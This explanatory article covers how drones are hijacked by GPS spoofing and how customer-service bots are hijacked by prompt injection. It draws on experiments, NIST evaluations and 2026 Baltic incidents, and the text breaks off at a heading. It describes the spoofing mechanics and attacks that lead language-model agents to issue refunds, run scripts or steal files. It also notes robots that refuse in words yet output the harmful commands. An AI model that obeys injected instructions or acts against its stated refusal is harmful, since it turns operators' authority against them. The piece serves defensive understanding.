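# How attackers hijack drones and customer-service bots

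## What counts as hijacking an autonomous agent?

Hijacking an autonomous agent means making it act for an outsider's purpose instead of its operator's. An autonomous agent is a machine or program, such as a delivery drone or customer-service bot, that chooses and carries out actions for someone without approval of each step. The operator is the person or organisation whose purposes the agent should serve. Delivery drones and customer-service bots both work in an open environment, where people the operator does not control can send them signals or messages or show them things.

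### How outside input becomes action

A small drone carries motion sensors, usually a camera, and a receiver that works out its position from the signals of navigation satellites such as GPS or Galileo. An onboard computer combines their readings into a constantly updated estimate of the drone's position and speed. The flight controller compares that estimate with the planned path and adjusts the motors to correct any difference. A command link, over radio or a mobile network, carries the operator's orders to the drone and the drone's reports back. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026), most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow waypoints, stay inside permitted areas and return home. If a false position puts the estimate ten metres east of the planned path, the flight controller therefore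 moves the drone ten metres west, even if it was on course.

A support bot runs a similar loop. It uses a language model, a program trained on text that produces text and, in an agent, also chooses actions. The operator writes a system prompt, the standing instructions on what the company sells and what the model may offer. Ordinary software combines the system prompt and the conversation so far into one input for the model. The model can then reply to the customer or request a tool, a function such as issuing a refund or resetting a password. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. The model therefore receives the company's rules and a stranger's message as text in the same input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many security weaknesses of such systems to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

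### Degrees of control

Attacks differ in how much control they give the outsider. The weakest only stop the agent, so that the drone lands or the bot no longer answers. The operator loses the agent's work, but the outsider can't use the agent, so this does not count as hijacking.

An outsider deflects an agent by pushing it off its task while leaving it running, without being able to choose where it ends up. For example, a drone may drift from its route, or a bot may read a planted instruction not to use its search function and give worse answers from then on. NIST lists this attack on bots among those that have been demonstrated. Deflection is the borderline case, and it counts as hijacking when the outsider's goal is to get the agent off its task, as when a smuggler needs a patrol drone to be away from one stretch of fence.

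Steering is hijacking in the full sense, because the outsider chooses the result, such as which field a drone flies to or what refund a bot pays out. Full seizure goes further. The outsider can keep giving orders, and the operator can no longer override them. Seizing a drone means holding its controls, and seizing a bot usually means running one's own programs on the machine that hosts it.

These grades matter when reading test results. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, and that goal can be almost anything. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average rate of 57% across five goals. The average doesn't show which goals the attackers could achieve. The mildest was getting an agent to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was getting it to download and run a malicious script, which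 can lead to full seizure. The most elaborate was getting it to steal files, delete the originals and send a ransom note.

### What hijacking is not

Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver gets nothing usable. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines jamming of satellite navigation as emissions that do not mimic the satellites' signals but interfere with a receiver's ability to pick them up and track them. Spoofing sends a counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as real. The FAA's definition of spoofing, reprinted in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), adds that it can produce a false position or time and that its effects can outlast the transmission. A jammed drone falls back on its fail-safe, an automatic response to losing its link or a reliable position. For a lost command link, Sharifi and colleagues list hovering, returning home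 and landing, depending on how the operator set up the autopilot. Jamming alone therefore mostly stops a drone or diverts it from its route, while spoofing can let an attacker steer it.

Jamming and spoofing can be hard for an operator to tell apart. Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a manual from a maker of aircraft instruments, warns that a spoofer who only partly captures a receiver produces effects much like jamming, while a receiver fully captured without detection gives misleading guidance for as long as the false signals last. A drone that loses its position may therefore have been exposed to a failed hijacking attempt. Sources also use the terms differently. Sharifi and colleagues classify transmitters that forge valid-looking control messages as a kind of jammer, and list takeover attempts among the consequences. By the definitions used here, those transmitters are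 spoofing the command link.

Hijacking also requires an outsider. An operator who flies a drone over a crowd, or tells a bot to mislead customers about their rights, is misusing an agent that is working as the operator wishes. Agents can also act wrongly without being attacked, as when a drone's compass fails or a language model invents a refund policy without anyone prompting it to. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) separates threats that arise from flaws inside the agent from those that external adversaries start. The company may lose the same amount of money either way, but making the model more accurate on honest questions may not protect it against someone who is trying to mislead it.

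People most often confuse hijacking with jailbreaking. NIST uses "jailbreaking" for a user's attempt to get round the restrictions on a model's output, typically to obtain text that the model would otherwise refuse to write. A user who coaxes a shop's bot into writing something offensive embarrasses the shop, but the bot has taken no action on the shop's accounts. The techniques overlap, though. An attacker can use a jailbreak to replace the system prompt with new instructions, and Xu and colleagues trace both jailbreaking and planted instructions to one underlying fault, "instruction boundary collapse", which is the failure to keep directives apart from the material they apply to. The distinction is also less clear once a model controls a machine. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes robots whose language model refuses a harmful order in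 words but still produces the commands to carry it out, so an agent's actions need checking regardless of its reply.

For bots, the counterpart to spoofing is prompt injection, which is input that a language model follows as an instruction against its operator's wishes. It is direct if the attacker sends the input, such as by typing it into the chat, and indirect if the agent meets it in other content, such as an email, a web page or an uploaded file. NIST reserves the phrase "agent hijacking" for the indirect kind, where the victim is often the user the agent is helping. That definition is too narrow for customer service, because a customer who gets the bot to pay an undeserved refund by typing instructions into the chat has turned it against its operator, the company, without planting instructions in other content.

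### Threat models

Whether an agent is secure depends on which attacker you have in mind. A threat model is a description of what that attacker wants, can reach, knows and can do. The table gives these details for two invented but ordinary cases.

| Part | Question | A parcel drone | A shop's support bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What result does the attacker want? | The parcel, delivered to a field of the attacker's choosing | A refund the attacker is not owed |
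| Access | What can the attacker reach? | The air around the drone, and so its antennas and camera, but not the operator's control room | The chat window, and any file or email the bot will open |
| Knowledge | What does the attacker know? | The make of drone and its usual route, but no secret keys | That the bot can issue refunds, but not its system prompt |
| Means | What can the attacker do? | Transmit from somewhere near the route while the drone passes | Open accounts and start as many conversations as the shop allows |

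NIST's scheme is broader because it also covers people who can corrupt a model's training data or alter the model itself. Suppliers and insiders can do this, but a stranger in an open environment normally has only two of the capabilities NIST lists: sending the model queries and changing resources it will later read.

Attackers' knowledge is the part that defenders most easily misjudge. Researchers grade it from white-box (the attacker knows everything about the system) through gray-box to black-box (the attacker can only send input and watch). Huang and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and common, but often weaker because they depend on trial and error. Even partial knowledge can make attacks much more effective. NIST's staff and the UK AI Security Institute designed attacks specifically for one model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. These succeeded 81%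 of the time in a simulated office, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. They also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging settings they weren't designed for. The percentages apply only to that model, which is now old, but the results still suggest that an attacker who has studied the model may need to know little about the company that deploys it.

### Four ways in

Sharifi and colleagues sort attacks on small drones by the part attacked, which can be communication, navigation, perception or software. Covering customer-service bots as well requires a slightly different division, by how the outsider's input reaches the agent.

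- The command link. The outsider sends orders that the drone takes for its operator's, or alters real ones on the way.
- The sensors. The outsider changes what the drone measures, either with false satellite signals, like those that diverted drones into Baltic airspace, or with something placed in view of its camera.
- The conversation. The outsider supplies words that the language model treats as instructions, directly or through a document.
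- The surrounding software. The outsider exploits the accounts, tools and permission checks around the agent, as in the takeovers of Instagram accounts through a support bot.

Most drones have no conversation to attack, and a chat-only bot has no radio link or sensors. But a newer drone that takes orders in plain language and interprets its surroundings with a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) can be attacked through all four routes.

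### Who is asking, and what may they ask for?

Before an agent acts on a message, authentication checks who sent it and authorisation checks whether that sender is allowed to request that action. A hotel clerk authenticates a guest by looking at their passport, and works out what to authorise by looking up which room the guest has paid for.

Now suppose the hotel has a porter with a master key. A guest writes another guest's room number on a luggage slip and gives it to the porter, who opens that room and brings down the suitcase. The porter was entitled to open the door, and the guest never lied about his name, but the hotel had no procedure for checking whether this guest could send the porter into that room. Computer scientists call a program in the porter's position a confused deputy. It has legitimate powers and is led to use them for someone who lacks them.

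The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates code into runnable form) that had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive their debugging output, and when one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records. Hardy found no faulty line of code, since the code had been correct until the company granted the extra permission. The compiler drew authority from both the user and the company, and in his words had "no way to keep them apart". His remedy was to replace bare file names with capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user with no right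 to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it.

A support bot with a refund tool is in the compiler's position, because it uses the company's power to pay at the request of people who have no such power. The bot's position is arguably worse. The compiler ran fixed code, in which a programmer could mark which authority each step was meant to use, whereas a language model chooses its steps from text that mixes the company's words with the requester's. Drones more often fail at the earlier check, which is identifying who sent the message. The FAA's *GPS Interference* briefing notes that GPS signals carry neither authentication nor encryption and that most devices "blindly trust" what they receive, so civil satellite navigation usually doesn't include that check.

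### Where drones and bots part company

Someone attacking a drone's radio link or receiver generally has to be within range during the flight, because signals fade with distance and hills and buildings block many of them. Height weakens this protection because, as the RNT Foundation points out, an aircraft has more transmitters in its line of sight. A support bot has no such protection, since anyone with an internet connection can reach it from any country at any hour.

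Hijacked drones and bots also differ in the harm they can do and in how hard that harm is to recognise. A drone has mass and speed, and it cannot freeze while someone investigates, because even its fail-safe has to keep it in the air or land it somewhere. Huang and colleagues observe that the command "move forward" is safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person, so no list of forbidden commands can protect a robot. A bot's refund request is similar in that it can be proper for one order and fraudulent for another, but software can check the relevant circumstances in a database before any money moves.

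Drones and customer-service bots may differ most in how easily an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance. A stranger at a chat window may need an afternoon to make a hundred attempts, while a drone's attacker must wait for another flight and risk discovery each time. When NIST's staff repeated each of their five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If all five had started at 57%, the formula would have predicted almost 100%, so some attacks were evidently much more likely than others to keep failing when repeated. Having many attackers has a similar effect. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants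 against 13 leading models, with at least one success against every model. The success rate varied sharply between models, which matters to a company choosing one, but a low rate is little comfort if a single wrong action by the company's bot can do serious damage.

Cryptography can settle who is commanding a drone in a way that it cannot for a bot. If the drone and its controller share a secret key, the controller can attach to each order a code that only a holder of the key could have computed, and the drone can reject any order without a valid code. Many drones lack a sound version of this check; Sharifi and colleagues point to tight limits on weight and power and to manufacturers' incompatible proprietary schemes. The check can secure the command link but not the camera, because the scene in front of the camera carries no such code. A bot's operator can use the same mathematics to confirm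 that a message came from a particular customer's account. The harder problem is that a verified customer can still type instructions that only the company has the right to give.

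## How do false satellite signals steer a drone?

False satellite signals make a drone's flight controller correct an error that does not exist, and the correction carries the drone off course. The attacker does not need the command link, a password or any flaw in the drone's code.

### From travel times to a position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the time at which the signal left. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution*, put the trip from a typical satellite of Galileo, the European system, at about 77 milliseconds when the satellite is overhead and 93 when it is low in the sky. Those times correspond to roughly 23,000 and 28,000 kilometres. An error of one microsecond shifts the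 distance by 300 metres, so the receiver cannot simply rely on its own clock. It treats the clock's error as one more unknown:

measured distance = true distance to the satellite + (receiver's clock error × speed of light)

A receiver has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites at once. The calculation also corrects for errors in the satellites' clocks and for delays in the atmosphere. Because the receiver works out its position from the signals' arrival times, an attacker who can shift those times can shift the calculated position.

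The signals are also weaker than the background radio noise by the time they reach the ground. Each satellite's open signal carries a published code, and a receiver finds the signal by comparing its own copy of the code with the incoming noise at different delays until the two match. A transmitter one kilometre from a drone is over 20,000 times closer than the satellite, so its signal can easily be stronger.

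Civilian signals had no protection against imitation for most of their history because their designers wanted everyone to be able to use them. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told a U.S. House subcommittee in July 2012 that a group of mostly Air Force officers settled the GPS design over a weekend in 1973. They planned a military signal, which the government later encrypted, and an open one with published specifications. The government deliberately degraded the open signal until 2000. When it stopped, position errors fell from the size of a football field to that of a small room, and engineers built civilian receivers into phones, power grids and drones. Humphreys compared the open signal to Monopoly money, which has a detailed design but no protection against forgery.

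### How a receiver comes to accept a counterfeit

To forge a position, an attacker picks a false point, works out when each satellite's signal would have arrived there, and transmits imitations with that timing. The receiver does its usual calculation and gets the false point as its position. The drone that Humphreys's team captured in 2012 had a standard safeguard that discards any satellite signal inconsistent with the rest. The safeguard failed because the counterfeit signals were all consistent with one another.

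The receiver must first switch from the real signals to the false ones. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways this can happen. In soft spoofing, the counterfeit arrives in step with the real signal, so the receiver detects the two as one. The attacker then makes the counterfeit stronger and gradually shifts its timing, and the receiver follows it without losing its lock. In hard spoofing, the counterfeit is out of step with the real signal and at first acts like jamming. The receiver loses the satellites, searches again and locks onto the counterfeit because it is stronger. This takes tens of seconds.

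Drones routinely lose satellites between tall buildings, and Noh and colleagues found that manufacturers treated the loss as a passing fault from which the drone should recover. Hard spoofing therefore worked on some consumer drones, even though earlier researchers had expected the break in reception to expose it.

Soft spoofing takes far more skill. In *Drone Hack* (2012), Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build a sophisticated spoofer from scratch in a year. They also warned that an off-the-shelf signal simulator would be enough to confuse a commercial drone. The cruder equipment has since become easier to get. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) describes studies in which researchers built portable spoofers from low-cost radio hardware and publicly available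 code.

### Why the drone moves the opposite way

Once the receiver has accepted the counterfeit, the drone's navigation obeys a simple relation:

reported position = true position + false offset

The flight controller knows only the reported position, and it moves the drone until that matches the target. Rearranging gives the drone's real location:

true position = target position − false offset

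Suppose a drone is hovering over a warehouse, and an attacker makes its reported position drift east by 1 metre every second. After the first second the drone appears to be a metre too far east, as if the wind had pushed it, so the controller moves it a metre west. This repeats every second. After 60 seconds, the reported position is 60 metres east of the true one, and the drone is 60 metres west of the warehouse. The drone's log records reported positions, so the drone appears in it to have stayed over the warehouse throughout, apart from the small errors of a normal hover.

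If false signals make a drone's reported position 60 metres east of its true position throughout a route, the drone flies 60 metres west of the planned path and reports its arrival that far from the delivery point. An operator who watches only the reported position on a map will see nothing wrong. To detect the error, someone would have to compare that position with a source that does not depend on the satellites, such as radar or a person watching the drone.

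An attacker who wants the drone at a particular place has to supply an offset equal to the drone's target position minus that place. The target position is fixed while the drone hovers, but it keeps changing when the drone flies a route, and the attacker may have to guess it. The calculation also holds only if the controller has had time to catch up and no other sensor contradicts the satellites. Real drones violate both conditions, and much of the experimental work is about what happens when they do.

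### The Texas demonstration

The best-known early test took place on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone about five feet long, the kind police forces used. Shepard and colleagues flew it without modifying it. Its navigation software combined the GPS receiver with an altimeter, a magnetic compass and motion sensors.

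The drone hovered 50 or 60 feet up (the team's accounts differ) while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop about 620 metres away. The team made the drone's reported position drift upwards, so the drone dived. A safety pilot took over at about 10 feet to prevent a crash.

The Hornet Mini measured its height with an altimeter, not GPS. But it used the vertical speed from GPS to predict its next height before each altimeter reading, and a false speed was enough to bring it down. A drone may therefore depend on satellites for measurements its designers thought they had assigned to another sensor.

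In the trials at White Sands and on the university's campus, the team showed short-term control in three dimensions. Precise steering was much harder because capturing the receiver breaks the feedback loop that keeps a drone stable. To restore it, the attacker has to track the drone's true position to within metres and adjust the false one in response. Shepard and colleagues judged it easy to crash a drone with a spoofer but difficult to fly it to a chosen place.

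Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) supplied the theory in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*. They count a drone as captured once the attacker can eventually dictate its estimates of position and speed, and they treat control after capture as a separate problem. They simulated finer kinds of control. In field tests they achieved what they call rudimentary control, which led to unrecoverable navigation errors and a crash. On the scale of control set out earlier, these tests fall between deflection and steering, because the attackers chose the drone's direction for a short time but did not bring it to a chosen place.

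### When the fail-safe uses the false signal

Noh and colleagues wanted to remove hostile drones from places such as airports, where jamming may leave a drone carrying explosives hovering over the people it threatens. The Texas team's model had left out a problem with consumer drones, which switch to a fail-safe when they detect a satellite fault. With government approval, Noh's group studied how four drone models responded to such a fault and then tried to steer each one.

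| Drone | Response to losing satellite position | Response when a signal returns | Largest error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Holds its height by air pressure | Hovers by satellite position | About 19° in 10 field trials |
| DJI Phantom 4 | Hovers using optical sensors | Hovers by satellite position | Under 3° in 10 field trials |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Hovers | Resumes its planned flight | 10° in 10 field trials |
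| 3DR Solo | Holds its height by air pressure | Stays in fail-safe until a pilot intervenes | Under 9° in simulation |

The first three drones all responded sensibly to losing their position, but they returned to satellite navigation as soon as a signal appeared, without checking whether it was genuine. The Phantom 4 took the longest to hijack because it also tracked Russia's GLONASS satellites, which the researchers had to disrupt too. Its optical sensors kept it in place until the software went back to relying on satellite position. Noh and colleagues suggest that these extra sensors may even have helped the attackers by making the drone fly more steadily and so follow the false signal more accurately.

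The Solo used a better rule and entered the fail-safe if the speed reported by GPS disagreed with the speed expected from its motion sensors for about a second. After that, false signals had no effect until a pilot switched the drone out of the fail-safe. An attacker would have to use soft spoofing and keep the false movement plausible enough not to trigger the fail-safe. Noh and colleagues showed that this could work in simulation, but they changed the position reported by the simulated receiver, so their result assumes that the radio attack, the most difficult part, has already succeeded.

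The field results also describe the direction the drone flew, not where it ended up. A 19° error puts a drone about 33 metres to one side after 100 metres of flight, while a 3° error puts it about 5 metres out. The attacker could correct the course, but only with equipment that tracks the drone. The researchers assumed the attacker had such equipment and a jammer for the remote control, and had already studied every model on the market. In the Bebop trials, they also knew the drone's destination, which an outside attacker would have to estimate.

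Returning home can fail for the same reason as hovering. A drone that navigates home by satellite stops when its reported position matches home, so with a constant 60-metre offset it lands 60 metres from home. Jamming the command link may be enough to start that return flight. Attackers can also exploit other protective features. Noh and colleagues recount a 2015 demonstration in which Huang and Yang forced a DJI drone to land by giving it a false position inside a no-fly zone that the manufacturer had added to keep people safe.

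A fail-safe offers real protection only if it can work without the input the attacker controls. But a drone that waits for a pilot, as the Solo did, may use up its battery over a road, and many drones respond to a low battery by trying to fly back to where they took off.

### Keeping control of newer drones

Those four models are old, and manufacturers have had time to respond. *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022) reports that a DJI Mavic 2 Pro resisted false signals, and concludes that DJI had fixed the weakness seen in earlier studies. The researchers inferred the fix from the drone's behaviour and earlier test results. Their signals were not synchronised with the real ones, so the result provides little evidence about soft spoofing.

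In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* (2022), Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues examined what it takes to fly a drone using only false GPS signals without crashing it. They built a signal generator that a person could control with a keyboard or joystick, and tested it on popular DJI and Autel drones in a controlled chamber. The drones remained vulnerable, but taking them over completely required carefully adjusting the false signals in real time.

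The Texas team had described the same difficulty ten years earlier. A recorded false route cannot respond when a gust of wind moves the drone or when its camera and receiver give conflicting readings, but a person watching the drone can. A test chamber makes the drone easy to watch, but it also removes the effects of weather, distance and the real satellites. Success there shows that false signals can manipulate the drone's software, but not how often an attacker would succeed over a town.

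Steering a drone all the way to a chosen landing place is much harder for an attacker than just getting a patrol drone out of the way or a parcel drone onto the wrong side of a fence.

### Several drones at once

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends the problem from single drones to groups and wider areas. Drones in a swarm can compare positions to check for false signals, but this check fails if every drone receives the same false offset, because the whole formation shifts while the distances between drones stay correct. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) addresses this case by looking for signs that the transmitter is nearby. A nearby transmitter's signals reach each drone differently in a way that signals from distant satellites would not.

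*GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) proposes spoofing a wide area from several synchronised transmitters at carefully chosen sites. Many defences look for a single source on the ground, so an attack from several places could weaken them. The attack also needs more equipment and coordination than one person with one transmitter is likely to have.

Small offsets also matter more in a group. According to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), most defences for single drones ignore false offsets of up to about 10 metres because ordinary GPS error can be that large. A lone drone over open fields can usually tolerate being 10 metres out of place, but this is unsafe for drones flying a few metres apart.

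These papers expand the threat model more than they change the older findings. They do not show that a stranger can now easily land a current delivery drone at a chosen address, and the Phantom results are not enough to tell whether one can.

### Signed signals

The most direct remedy is to make the satellite's signal hard to forge by using cryptographic authentication. Galileo has offered this to civilians since 24 July 2025, under the name Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Sharifi and colleagues' statement that only military systems have it is therefore out of date.

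Galileo satellites add a short code, computed with a secret key, to the data they broadcast, and reveal the key only later, when it is too late for an attacker to use it. A receiver stores the data and the code until the key arrives, then uses the key to check that they match. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that every truck and bus newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must carry a tachograph (a device that records driving) that can perform this check. One chip maker has built the check into hardware for small devices. The Centre lists drone navigation as a use that is still emerging.

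Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA, helps a drone only if its receiver uses Galileo and performs the authentication check. For GPS, the RNT Foundation's *Galileo OSNMA Initial Service is now Operational!* (2025) cites only a US advisory board's recommendation for a similar service. Galileo's operators plan to broadcast authentication for GPS data as well.

OSNMA confirms that the navigation data came from Galileo, but it doesn't protect the signal's arrival time, which a receiver uses to calculate its position. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) points out that an attacker can leave the genuine data intact and change the apparent timing. The receiver then verifies every message but still calculates a false position.

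Galileo's Signal Authentication Service (SAS) is meant to close this gap. The satellite encrypts the code that receivers use for timing, so an attacker cannot predict it. The receiver records a fragment and checks it once the matching key arrives. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes a service still in testing, with encryption on nearly all the satellites due in 2026. In September 2026, Galan-Figueras and colleagues reported that only two satellites were transmitting the encrypted code and that at most one was in view at a time. One satellite cannot give a position, so they placed an antenna at a known point near Leuven in Belgium and used the signal to authenticate the time. They believe this is the first such result from an authenticated civilian signal.

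Even a complete service will check signals only after a delay. In the test by Galan-Figueras and colleagues, the check came at least 10 seconds after the signal, and a new one was possible every 30 seconds. An offset growing at 1 metre a second moves a drone 30 metres between checks. The receiver also has to download encrypted code fragments in advance. An attacker might still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late. The researchers did not study this attack, but they say a receiver can look for traces of it in the signal's strength and shape.

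### Antennas, motion sensors and cameras

Real satellite signals come from many parts of the sky, while a lone spoofer's signals all come from one direction. A receiver with several antennas can measure that direction and suppress all signals from it. The extra antennas add cost and weight, which are both tightly limited on a small drone, and Galan-Figueras and colleagues caution that such methods cannot always tell a subtle spoofer's signals from real ones.

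Cheaper receivers can watch for a sudden rise in signal strength, or for the distorted match that appears when a real and a false signal overlap. An attacker whose signal is only slightly stronger than the satellites' may escape the first check. The second is prone to false alarms because signals reflected from buildings cause similar distortion, particularly when the receiver is moving. When the signals overlap, however, the real one is usually still present. In *SemperFi*, Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues designed a single-antenna drone receiver that tries to recover it, using the drone's motion-sensor fail-safe as a guide. If this works in flight, the drone can continue its journey after detecting an attack.

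Motion sensors offer an independent check on GPS, since no radio signal can make an accelerometer register a turn. Bor (2026), in *Autonóm drónrendszerek kiberbiztonsága*, a Hungarian review of drone security, recommends combining them with several GPS receivers. Extra receivers alone are weak protection because a strong counterfeit signal can take over all of them. Motion sensors drift because they measure changes in movement, and small errors add up to large errors in position. A defender therefore has to allow for some disagreement between the sensors and GPS.

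In his testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, Humphreys estimated that an attacker might give a small drone a false acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared without detection, against 0.1 for a larger aircraft with better sensors. Even the lower figure produces a position error of 180 metres after a minute. He also said that navigation systems in crewed aircraft use GPS to correct the drift of their motion sensors, so a slow enough attack can corrupt the readings that are supposed to expose it. Checking GPS against the motion sensors therefore works best against abrupt attacks, though it also makes slow attacks require more skill.

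A camera does not drift in the same way if the drone can match the ground to a stored map. Simpler systems, such as the Phantom 4's optical sensors, only follow the texture of the ground to stay in place. That is enough to resist a false drift while hovering, but not to identify which street the drone is over. Cameras also need light and recognisable ground, so they can fail in fog or over open water. Humphreys told the subcommittee that GPS became the centre of drone navigation because it works in all weather and does not drift. Using a camera also adds a risk, because strangers can put things in front of it.

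Shepard and colleagues proposed in 2012 that regulators judge the whole navigation system rather than prescribe any one defence. A system would count as spoof-resistant if it either detected or was unaffected by each of four standard laboratory attacks. For detection to be of much use, the drone would also need a way to keep flying without GPS. They wanted the rule to cover non-recreational drones above 18 pounds, which would have excluded the roughly 10-pound drone they had captured at White Sands.

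## Have drones been diverted by false signals outside experiments?

False signals have probably diverted drones outside experiments, but no public record proves it for any single flight. Governments have blamed Russian interference for several drones that strayed into the Baltic states in 2026, and Iran claimed to have captured an American drone with false satellite signals in 2011. These governments had motives for saying so, and they have not published the flight logs or radio recordings that others would need to check the claims.

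The recent cases result from the war in Ukraine. Ukraine sends long-range attack drones against ports and oil sites in north-western Russia, close to the borders of Estonia, Latvia and Finland. From March 2026, some of these drones entered the airspace of NATO countries.

### The Latvian oil depot, 7 May

Two drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace on 7 May and hit an oil depot at Rēzekne, about 40 kilometres from the border. They damaged four empty tanks and injured nobody, according to *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026). Ukraine later confirmed that it had launched the drones at targets in Russia.

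The explanation of how the drones got there changed within days. The Media Line's *Drones That Hit Oil Facility in Latvia Likely Misdirected From Ukraine* reports that Latvian officials first suggested jamming had disoriented them. In Dovhaniuk's *Latvian police confirm two drones crashed into oil depot in Rezekne*, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, promises an apology if it is confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and that Russian electronic warfare had pushed them off course. By 10 May he said an investigation had proved that Russia deliberately redirected them. His statement, as quoted in haqqin.az's *Киев подтвердил*, does not identify the investigators or include any measurements.

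Höller calls Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia uses this tactic. The statement is good evidence that Ukraine launched the drones, because admitting it was embarrassing, but weaker evidence that Russia diverted them, because blaming Russia also reduced Ukraine's responsibility for damaging a friendly country's depot.

Two drones hit the same depot, possibly without anyone choosing it as their target. Mediafax's *Letonia sugerează că tehnologiile rusești de bruiaj ar fi putut redirecționa dronele* reports this explanation from Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for autonomous systems. Some long-range drones carry software that searches for a preprogrammed target, and the Latvian tanks may have looked enough like Russian ones. If he is right, interference only had to bring the drones into the area, and their own software then led them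 to the depot. Latvian officials had no direct confirmation of this either.

The Latvian army's inquiry found some shortcomings but led to no disciplinary penalties, and its final report is classified, according to nra.lv's *Dronu incidents Rēzeknē; atklāta jauna informācija, ko nedrīkst publicēt*.

### The drone shot down over Estonia, 19 May

Twelve days later, a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a drone over central Estonia. Estonian World's *NATO jet shoots down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia* reports that the pilots identified the drone by sight before firing, and that Estonia's defence minister said it was probably Ukrainian. Ukraine apologised about two hours later.

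Estonia and Ukraine both blamed Russia, but only Ukraine alleged hijacking. The Estonian military said the flight had taken place amid intense electronic warfare, including Russian jamming of GPS, according to Știrile ProTV's *Comunicatul oficial al NATO după ce un avion F-16 românesc a doborât*. A drone could get lost in those conditions. Ukraine's foreign ministry claimed that Russia was redirecting the drones, and that "Moscow does this on purpose", as quoted in Defense News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026). That claim needs evidence about what signals this drone's receiver accepted.

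Wiebe de Jager, a Dutch drone specialist, thought spoofing was possible but unproven. He pointed out in EenVandaag's *Een drone van de vijand hacken?* that Ukraine knows the risk and increasingly uses drones that navigate by camera and digital map, which are harder to disrupt. It was unclear whether this drone relied on GPS.

Russia has often denied interfering with navigation and has called such accusations a smear. Its officials blamed the Baltic states instead. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said in April that they and Finland would "face consequences" for supposedly opening their airspace to Ukrainian drones. Hours before the shootdown, Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed, without evidence, that Latvia planned to let Ukraine launch drones from its territory. Latvia denied it, and Ukraine said it had never asked to use any of these countries' airspace.

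### The Vilnius alert, 20 May

The next day an air alert sent Lithuania's president, prime minister, members of parliament and the residents of Vilnius to shelters. Flights at the capital's airport stopped. Radar had picked up what looked like a drone in Belarus, near the border. Lithuania's defence minister said he did not know whether it was Ukrainian, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Λιθουανία* (2026).

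ČT24's *Litva se vzpamatovává z leteckých poplachů. Ukázaly slabiny obrany i civilní ochrany* cites unnamed sources who said the object entered Latvia from Russia, followed the border, crossed into Belarus, returned to Latvia and then entered Lithuania, where radar lost it near Merkinė. Searchers found nothing. The winding route is consistent with a drone that had lost track of its position, but it could also come from joining separate radar contacts into one track.

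Without wreckage, nobody has publicly established what the object behind the alert was, let alone what signals it received. Livingstone's *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) therefore goes further than the evidence when it presents the alert as Russian interference reaching the Lithuanian capital. Radar contacts can be uncertain. Daily Baltic's *Lithuania ends search for unidentified airborne object* (2026) reports that in a later alarm, on 3 October, Lithuania closed the airspace around Vilnius airport and NATO scrambled fighters for an object that nobody found. The head of the crisis centre said it might have been an anomaly or a flock of birds. Radar also misses real drones. ČT24 describes one that crashed in the Utena district in May without appearing on radar, and the defence minister took almost a week to confirm that it was Ukrainian.

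### Thirty-six transmitters

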